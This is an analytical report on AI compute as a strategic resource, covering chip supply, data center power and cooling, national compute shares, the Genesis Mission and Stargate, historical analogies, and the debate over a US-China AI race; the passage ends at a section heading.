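# AI Compute as a Strategic Resource and the Data Center Race in the United States, China and the Gulf States

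## What AI compute is and who has it

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialized chips housed in data centers, which supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The governments of the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia now treat this capacity as a national asset. Officials and company leaders compare building it to the Manhattan Project, the space race, the oil industry or a public utility. The United States requires licenses for exports of AI chips and has ordered its agencies to speed up permits. China is building a national computing network. The Gulf states, where Iran attacked data centers in 2026, are planning campuses that will draw as much power as a city.

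*The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated in June that the biggest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). It put worldwide spending, including by governments, at almost $1 trillion. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry.

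### From chips to a campus

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, an American designer of graphics processors (GPUs), supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

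Chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", based on the speed of one Nvidia H100. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. China reports its national compute in EFLOPS, each a quintillion (a billion billion) operations per second. Roughly a thousand H100s provide one EFLOPS when they calculate with 16-bit numbers. The same chips score higher with shorter, less precise numbers, so an EFLOPS total means little without the precision used.

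Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal values until the model's output fits the data. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by an optical network engineer, describes them as acting like a single system, so the fast links between chips are as much a part of the machine as the chips. Inference means running the finished model for its users. One request needs far fewer chips than training, and operators can put copies of a model in many places, though not too far from its users. According to Cruzes, training is harder to move than inference and has more extreme power and cooling demands. Inference draws power steadily throughout the day and often accounts for most of the total energy use.

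All of that power turns into heat. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. GPU racks now commonly exceed that limit, in which case operators pipe liquid to the chips or immerse the chips in it. Because denser racks change the cooling system and therefore how much water the site uses, a water permit can limit the number of chips. Hot countries can manage without cool air or much water if they have energy to spare. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) makes this point about the Gulf, where oil and gas make up for the hot climate.

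The number of chips a data center can run depends on its electricity supply and the power needed per chip. By December 2025, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts (MW), according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, a campus supplied with 1 gigawatt (GW), about the output of a typical nuclear power plant, could run roughly 500,000 chips.

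1. Dividing 200 MW by 100,000 chips gives 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the servers and network around it.
2. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts each, it runs 500,000 chips, provided that the 2 kilowatts already include cooling.
3. If they do not, part of the gigawatt has to go to cooling and power conversion. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE: the power entering the site divided by the power reaching the computers. With an assumed PUE of 1.2, about 833 MW reaches the computers, enough for some 417,000 chips.

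A 1 GW campus of this generation therefore holds between 400,000 and 500,000 chips. As a rough check, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 GW, or at most 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. This is consistent with the campus estimate if one GB200 does the work of about three H100s.

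The chips also account for most of the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current data center. Using their own model, they estimate that a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The campus in the example is ten times larger and would earn nearly $2 billion a month at that rate, which explains much of the industry's impatience with permits.

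### Why compute can be strategic when software cannot

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that because compute is physical and bounded, governments can track where it is and who owns it, which they cannot do with data. Anyone with a program can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad in minutes, while a data center stays in place.

AI compute is also slow to build. The same researchers estimate that a large operator needs about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war with Iran) and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out initial planning and land permits. Getting electricity is usually the hard part. In 2023 a new power source in the United States took five years on average to connect to the grid, and buyers in North America now wait more than two years for a large transformer. Some operators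 avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power from gas on site. This can save a year or more, but it costs more to run, pollutes the neighborhood and does not scale easily to several gigawatts.

Even a company with land, power and cash may not get the chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in a May paper that chip production had become a binding constraint on the buildout in 2026, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. CNAS (2026) concludes that the United States has more leverage than before over where each chip goes.

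Compute, however, loses its strategic value much faster than an oil field or a railway. Operators replace servers every three to six years, so a leading country has to keep buying new ones to stay ahead. Governments also count chips less accurately than the argument implies, as the smuggling estimates below show. A separate dispute is whether a lead in compute brings any lasting advantage, and the comparisons with the Manhattan Project and oil depend on the answer.

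What the physical character of compute does give states is a series of points at which they can grant or deny access:

- China mines 60 to 70 percent of the world's rare earths and processes nearly 90 percent, by Heyes's figures, and produces most of its gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Beijing has restricted exports of such materials in reply to US controls.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Netherlands can therefore decide who gets to make advanced chips at scale.
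- Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Heyes names Samsung, in South Korea, as the only other contract manufacturer of comparable scale.
- Washington can refuse a license for the sale of chips whose designers are American. It was tightening these rules as recently as November, when, by the account in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department moved to scrutinize sales to third-party data centers abroad.
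- The government on whose land the data center would stand controls permits, water and, in many countries, the connection to the grid.
- The home government of the company that runs the data center can give that company orders, even about a building on another continent.
- Whoever provides the service can throttle it or cut it off. A country that has the building but not the model also depends on the provider for updates.

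No country has all seven inputs to AI compute. The United States is strong at designing chips and operating data centers but weak at fabrication. China has the minerals, land and power but lacks the machines.

### Where the compute stands

No government or international body publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, so all figures for national shares are estimates, and they measure different things. The newest, added to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, use customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an older method, adding up the known clusters in each country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that bought them, wherever the chips are, using earnings reports, disclosures and industry analysts' work.

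| What the estimate measures | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10%, including Chinese-made chips |
| Performance of known AI clusters (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owning company (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | over 70%, for five companies alone | just over 5% |

The methods give similar figures for the United States, but their figures for China differ by a factor of three, partly because of secrecy. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, advises readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The lowest figure, 5 percent, also deliberately excludes chips smuggled in despite US export controls and capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

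Smuggling alone might account for most of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the volume on sale in China's black market. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or about 4 percent of the world total of 17.1 million. Adding that to the 5 percent of legally bought chips gives roughly 9 percent. That is close to 10 percent, but the smuggling estimate is uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or from under 2 percent to more than 9 percent of the world total.

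Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. China's official compute totals are also hard to compare, because they cannot easily be converted into any of the shares in the table.

The customs-based estimate leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent. When they wrote, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

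The headline figures include the Gulf in that remainder without listing it separately, which is an awkward gap given how much of the diplomacy concerns Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. The UAE's claim to importance has so far rested on its plans and the speed of construction. In the Carnegie model, it ranks first among ten countries for the value of a new data center, ahead of the United States, but drops to sixth if a prolonged war delays construction by a year and raises building and insurance costs.

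Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This figure can't replace a count of chips, because a data center may be a modest server hall or a campus the size of the one in Abilene.

### Who owns it and who runs it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, several times the share of all Chinese companies combined. These estimates reflect practical control, because Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria.

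The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI therefore began a separate dataset in September for the compute that leading developers use, which it describes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its researchers had already concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models.

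When a data center's building, owner and users are in different countries, more than one government has a claim to authority over it. International law lets a state regulate both what happens on its territory and what its own nationals, including companies, do abroad. A data center that Microsoft runs in Kenya therefore falls under both Kenyan and American authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how common this is. It covers 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a combined $360 billion, and records each operator's nationality where it could be found.

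US companies ran 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects that mentioned AI, they ran 27 percent and accounted for 56 percent of the value. Chinese companies ran 8 percent of all projects, with 5 percent of the value. Domestic operators other than American and Chinese firms had 11 percent of the value. A government that pays for a data center at home in the name of digital sovereignty may therefore find that a foreign company, answerable to a foreign government, runs the most expensive part of it.

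The main finding, that data centers are often run by firms from another country, looks sound, but the exact shares are uncertain. Richardson and colleagues could identify no operator for 53 percent of the projects, which held 36 percent of the value. American firms ran three-quarters of the rest, measured by value. But the researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies, ten of them American, twelve Chinese and only four from elsewhere, so they were more likely to miss a small local operator than Amazon. They also used investment to estimate computing power, because few projects publish their chip counts, and they counted planned projects together with finished ones. Their search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf campuses became known.

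A legal claim also does not amount to control. Richardson and colleagues note that a government's power to shut off a machine or read its data depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split further up the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in that chain, while one position is located on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov write that neither a company's headquarters nor a physical location establishes government control by itself.

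The host still has some advantages. It can tax the operator, inspect the site and insist on local partners, and a company that has sunk billions into a building cannot easily leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think these advantages are large enough for democracies to compete for them.

### Public accountability

In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. The same researchers attribute part of the UAE's speed to its officials' power to direct state-owned utilities. An American project has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Each is a source of delay for the builder, but it may also be the only place where anyone has to listen to people who live nearby or share the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would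 keep review but speed it up for projects that offer something in return, such as clean power, investment in the grid or tax commitments. It therefore matters which steps a government shortens, and what the public loses or gets in exchange.

Public accountability here means that the public can learn who made a decision and on what terms, object to it, know who pays, and have a legislature, court or regulator check it. Five questions help assess accountability, and they apply equally to a company's contract, a president's order and a ruler's decree.

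- Who decided? The answer should name the person, agency or company that could have said no. With compute this is often unclear, because a government announces a project that private firms own and finance.
- What was disclosed? The relevant facts include the power and water a site will use, the number of chips, the customers and the terms of any public support, and it matters whether they came out before the decision or after it. Even basic facts can be missing. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wanted to compare the number of US data centers built in 2025 with earlier years and, as he reports in Yglesias (2026), in *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, could not find the answer.
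- Who could object? A hearing counts for little if nobody at it has the power to change the plan.
- Who pays? The company buys the chips, but taxpayers may forgo revenue and other electricity customers may share the cost of new lines and power plants. The Carnegie model values typical state tax incentives at $338 million for one 100 MW site.
- Who checks? A check requires a body independent of the people who made the decision, with access to the facts and the authority to alter or stop the project.

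## The Genesis Mission and comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the space race and oil

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The request is the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which the commissioners approved unanimously. The report defines AGI as AI that at least equals human ability in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

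The commissioners wanted to give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the project to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's procurement system. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so AI companies could have gotten scarce equipment ahead of ordinary customers.

The space race comparison came next, in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and tells Americans they must win it "just like we won the space race". Its three signatories, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls on the country to "Build, Baby, Build!"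 and on federal agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related money, giving less where those rules might make the money less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but does not define "prudent".

In December 2025, Jacob Helberg wrote in the preamble to Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, that the 21st century runs on compute as the 20th ran on oil and steel. Helberg had been one of the twelve commissioners in 2024 and was by then an under secretary of state.

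### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on November 24, 2025. The White House's announcement that day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), named the Apollo program as the inspiration instead. Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentioned both in a Department of Energy statement.

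The Mission differs from what the commissioners had asked for. Its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, and the order doesn't mention AGI. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, is to build a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform. The department gathers federal datasets and uses them to train models for particular sciences. AI agents then propose hypotheses and plan experiments, automated laboratories run some of these experiments, and the results go back into the system as new data. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

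The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge. By its first anniversary, the Mission had 33 challenges and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. A $293 million call for proposals in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The department had also switched on Lux, the Mission's first AI supercomputer, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

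These mostly measure activity. Nobody can yet say whether research has become more productive, and the department would first need an agreed way to measure productivity.

Funding is the Mission's weak point. Trump's order set no defined budget and came amid large cuts to federal research grants, as Scientific American noted when he signed it. The White House later requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. Both chambers of Congress rejected that request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft in November would provide at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress has not passed a 2027 budget for the Mission, and a stopgap law keeps the department at 2026 funding levels until December 11.

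Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion, though an agency can meet such a commitment with money it already has. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar help, a figure that depends on how they price their contributions. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

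Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, told Wilkinson that the lack of money limits the Mission's impact and that it cannot reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has also rejected reports that his office diverts money from other research to pay for Genesis.

Congress's vote on the budget is the main outside check on the Mission, but it does not cover the computing time that companies provide. The order requires a yearly report to the president on the platform's status, research results and partnerships with companies. It does not require the department to publish the report or send it to Congress, and it gives no one a right to enforce its terms in court.

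### The argument for racing

The case for moving quickly is stronger than the slogans suggest. With more compute, a developer can train larger models, test more research ideas and run more copies of a finished model. The number of copies matters more now that models work as agents on long tasks. A country with ten times the chips can put roughly ten times as many agents to work on designing a weapon, developing a drug or finding software flaws.

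Better AI makes a country more powerful. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to combat aircraft, where a small fleet of the newest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. A country that buys its aircraft abroad also risks losing access to them in a crisis. If AI follows this pattern, a country in second place may gain little from having many older models.

Finally, a lead may compound. Alexander (2026) notes in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* that AI agents have begun to match human programmers, which speeds up work on AI. The leading developer's models help it build better ones sooner, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. On this view, a one-year delay could put the country more than a year behind, because the leader's advantage would grow in the meantime.

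Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency than about too little regulation. The two now lead the commission, whose *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's efforts to control every layer of AI from chips to models.

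The argument would justify considerable haste if every step were true. It would fail if rivals could quickly copy the leader's discoveries, if they were pursuing a different goal, or if compute mattered less than its supporters assume.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were both smaller than today's buildout. In a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Deborah Stine put each at 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. The biggest US technology companies are spending about 2 percent of GDP on compute this year, five times that share. Adjusted for inflation, this year's spending is more than three times the full cost of both programs combined.

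The Genesis Mission, whose founding order makes the comparison, is tiny as a share of GDP. Today, 0.4 percent of GDP would be roughly $134 billion a year. The $1.2 billion that Congress refused was less than a hundredth of that.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Genesis Mission | Private US buildout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost as share of GDP | 0.4% at peak | 0.4% at peak | under 0.004% (2027 request) | about 2% (2026) |
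| Who pays | federal government | federal government | federal agencies, with help from companies | companies, their investors and lenders |
| Who owns the result | federal government | federal government | depends on agreements with partners | companies |
| Secrecy | extreme | low | public program, some restricted data | trade secrets |
| Control by Congress | a few leaders knew | yearly budget votes | yearly budget votes | no vote on the total |
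| Finish line | a working bomb | a person on the Moon by 1970 | double research productivity in a decade | none |

Kuiken defended his proposal by pointing out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied on contracts with industry. But in both cases the government set the goal, paid the bills and owned what it had paid for. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A company building a data center today chooses the site, decides what to run there and keeps the profit. The comparison with the railway and telecom booms, which Alexander mentions, fits better on these points because private investors paid for both and neither had a defined endpoint.

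The Manhattan Project is also an odd model for anyone who wants public accountability. Its leaders hid its budget from nearly all of Congress. Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating war spending, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the project's plants and learned the details only after he became president in 1945. Congress put the atomic program under a civilian commission in 1946, after the bombs had been built. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was a plausible reason for wartime secrecy, but the same secrecy is harder to justify for a commercial data center in peacetime.

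Apollo shows that a government can race in the open. Congress voted on NASA's budget every year, and the public watched launches on television. Legislators did not necessarily slow the race. After President Kennedy proposed a joint Moon expedition with the Soviet Union in 1963, Congress barred NASA from spending money on one without congressional approval.

Both programs also had a clear endpoint. Engineers tested a bomb in July 1945 and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, and people could then debate what to do next. The Action Plan's goal of "dominance" has no clear endpoint, so there is no obvious time to end emergency measures adopted to pursue it. The USCC named a more specific target, AGI, but people who accept its definition could still disagree over whether a given system meets it.

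### How governments misjudge their rivals

The fear of a German atomic bomb that drove the Manhattan Project turned out to be exaggerated. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was far from building one. The project continued, with Japan as the target.

The United States made a more expensive mistake in the 1950s, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap". In August 1958, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. By September 1961, with photographs from spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was ahead. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960,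 and his administration continued a buildup that eventually gave the country 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Rivals can also be stronger than they look. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a similar surprise in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. According to Stanford HAI, people in the broader American debate had not expected it, and its ability and efficiency shocked investors and gave Nvidia the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

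JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* explains that such surprises recur because both governments and their companies have little reason to disclose progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition usually stays hidden until an event exposes it.

Kuiken responds to this uncertainty by always assuming that China may be further ahead than expected, without waiting for intelligence agencies to confirm it. This is a reasonable precaution, but as a basis for spending it has the flaw that ruined the missile estimates, because no finding about China could ever show that the United States had done enough. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap. The equivalent for AI would be a better count of chips, and current estimates of China's share still range from 5 to 15 percent.

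### Whether compute is the new oil

Oil and compute both require huge upfront investment, face export restrictions and play a role in civilian economies and military power, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Compute is less like oil in the properties that made oil a weapon.

Governments can store oil in underground caverns for decades. They can also stockpile chips, but chips lose value so quickly that this would be useful only for a year or two before an expected embargo. Unused computing time can't be stored at all.

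Chip embargoes also work differently from oil embargoes. When Arab producers cut off supplies in 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, but importers could buy from other countries because one barrel is much like another. A country that loses access to the best AI chips has few other sellers to turn to. But it can rent computing time abroad over the internet and try to make its own chips, whereas a country without oil deposits cannot create them. CSIS concludes that compute has several chokepoints but no single place that one power could capture. This means no country can dominate compute as oil producers once dominated oil, but every country is exposed to more limited pressure.

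Compute also isn't used up the way oil is, because a chip can repeat the same calculation for years. Data centers do use up electricity and, with some cooling systems, water.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) find the oil parallel more useful for understanding the relationship between companies and states. In the 20th century, Western oil companies signed concessions that gave them exclusive rights over land in the Middle East and a degree of control that weakened the host government. AI companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centers and models on terms that the companies largely define. The paper acknowledges that the roles differ, since oil companies came to buy a resource in the host's ground, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Yew and colleagues worry that this presentation hides what the AI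 companies take away.

The same researchers reproduce two maps, each from a company that was selling the product it told countries they needed. On the first, from 1942, the oil company Esso called oil the "key to victory". The second, from a 2024 Nvidia investor presentation, shows Nvidia's part in national AI projects around the world.

### Whether China and the United States want the same prize

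Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned early about race language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running or winning one. Even if nobody is racing, such talk can crowd out discussion of how to develop AI safely, and it can prompt others to start. A real race raises the risk of conflict and rewards developers who neglect safety and governance, and its winner may end up with too much power. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

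In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first and gain a decisive advantage. He also argues that American insistence that the two countries are racing to AGI could bring about such a race.

Testimony to Congress this April, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), supports the factual part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and robots. They also spend less. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The spending gap is limited evidence of different goals,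 because export controls and a lack of capital would also hold down China's spending if it were racing as hard as it could.

Supporters of the race framing have several replies. Chan himself says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to reach AGI, so the state's priorities don't fully describe what Chinese companies are pursuing. He also describes China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", and in a later Brookings explainer he called AI a contest between nations "over global power and influence". Official silence is also weak evidence that a country isn't racing. The Soviet Union denied for two decades, until 1989, that it had tried to beat the Americans to the Moon.

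Another reply is that a lead can matter even if the two countries want different things. Even if China wanted AI only for factories and hospitals, its army could still use the models. This seems right, and it is a stronger argument, but it supports staying ahead in military uses and protecting access to chips more than it supports a crash program for AGI. Chan, who wants the United States to keep its lead, also wants the two governments to consider common safety protocols and channels for warning each other about misuse.

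Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that talk can produce a race is harder to test. Clancy and Naugle's model includes this mechanism. Once leaders in the model judge their country's AI by comparison with an adversary's, each side's gains give the other a reason to add chips, power and skilled workers, and then to sabotage its opponent's supply. The model shows that a race could begin even if neither side wanted one, but Clancy and Naugle derived it by reasoning from assumptions and have not yet turned it into a simulation.

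### Whether compute decides the outcome

Clancy and Naugle also assume that a country's AI power follows from its total compute, and they leave out improvements that make training more efficient. Many policy documents make the same assumption without stating it. The evidence for it goes back to a 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They measured how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, a quantity called the loss, and found that it falls smoothly as training compute rises:

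loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 10^(−0.05), or about 89 percent, of its previous value. The improvement is steady but expensive, since each further 11 percent cut requires ten times as much compute. Developers planning ever larger data centers could rely on the formula to estimate what they would get for their spending, assuming the training method stayed the same.

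*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can match last year's result with about a sixth of the compute. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government.

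A training run of 10^26 operations is small by the standards of current data centers. The Abilene site's estimated 100,000 chips, each about as powerful as three H100s, can reach up to 300 EFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, which is fairly typical, the site can complete the run in just under ten days. The compute that companies are building must therefore be mainly for other uses, such as research experiments and running models for customers.

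Compute remains important despite Kaplan's evidence. He calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas on many chips. A country with more chips can run more of these tests. Efficiency gains may also make a large stock of chips more valuable, because each chip then does more useful work.

A rough calculation shows what a lead in compute might be worth. Suppose a follower has the same algorithms as the leader but only a seventh of the compute, about the ratio between China and the United States in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. The time it trails behind is

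lag in years = ln(7) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency alone grows sixfold, the lag is about 13 months. If the leader's compute also grows two and a half times a year, g is 15 and the lag shrinks to just under nine months. Fast progress makes a given lead in chips shorter in time, though each month of it then contains more progress. The calculation ignores secrecy, talent and how each country divides its chips between uses.

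Chan puts the actual gap at "several months or more". Chinese developers have kept it that small by saving compute. Many of their models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text. DeepSeek also reduced the number of earlier words that its model compares with each new one, and several companies store a model's internal values in shorter, less precise numbers. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. That is around 3 × 10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of 10^26, but it excludes earlier experiments. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for the USCC, that China's practice of publishing models openly has helped its developers stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

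The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Chan agrees that distillation happens on a large scale and that companies should stop it, but says it improves a model only up to a point and cannot explain original work that American researchers recognize.

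To the extent that the committee is right, the Chinese record is weaker evidence that developers can do without compute, since part of the work ran on American chips. The committee's account also weakens the claim that a lead compounds. If a follower can learn from a leader's model by asking it questions, the leader loses some of its advantage with every release.

The public record may also overstate China's position. Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu, said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap with the United States may be growing, because American companies keep many of their models private while Chinese companies publish theirs. American laboratories do have stronger unreleased models, which supports his warning. Compute looks like a large advantage, and whether it becomes decisive depends mostly on how much AI can speed up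 its own development.

### President Trump on AI risk and China

President Trump's statements this fall show how framing AI as a race limits what Washington is willing to do about its risks. On September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a new AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Energy Department now also describes the Genesis Mission's tools as "Super Intelligence".

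In early November Trump sounded more open to rules, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

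The condition about China means that disputed estimates of Chinese progress directly affect domestic policy. If officials believe China is a few weeks behind, almost any safeguard will seem to cause too much delay, while a gap of a year would leave time for testing and public review. Trump did not say how far behind would be too far, or who would measure the gap.

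## Stargate, the private data center program announced at the White House

Stargate is a program to build AI data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, but private companies own and finance the sites.

OpenAI and Microsoft first used the name Stargate in 2024, for a planned $100 billion supercomputer. On the day of the White House announcement, the two companies signed a new agreement that let OpenAI go elsewhere for new computing capacity if Microsoft declined to provide it. Oracle, a database company that was expanding into AI cloud services, became the main supplier for the new sites.

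### The White House announcement

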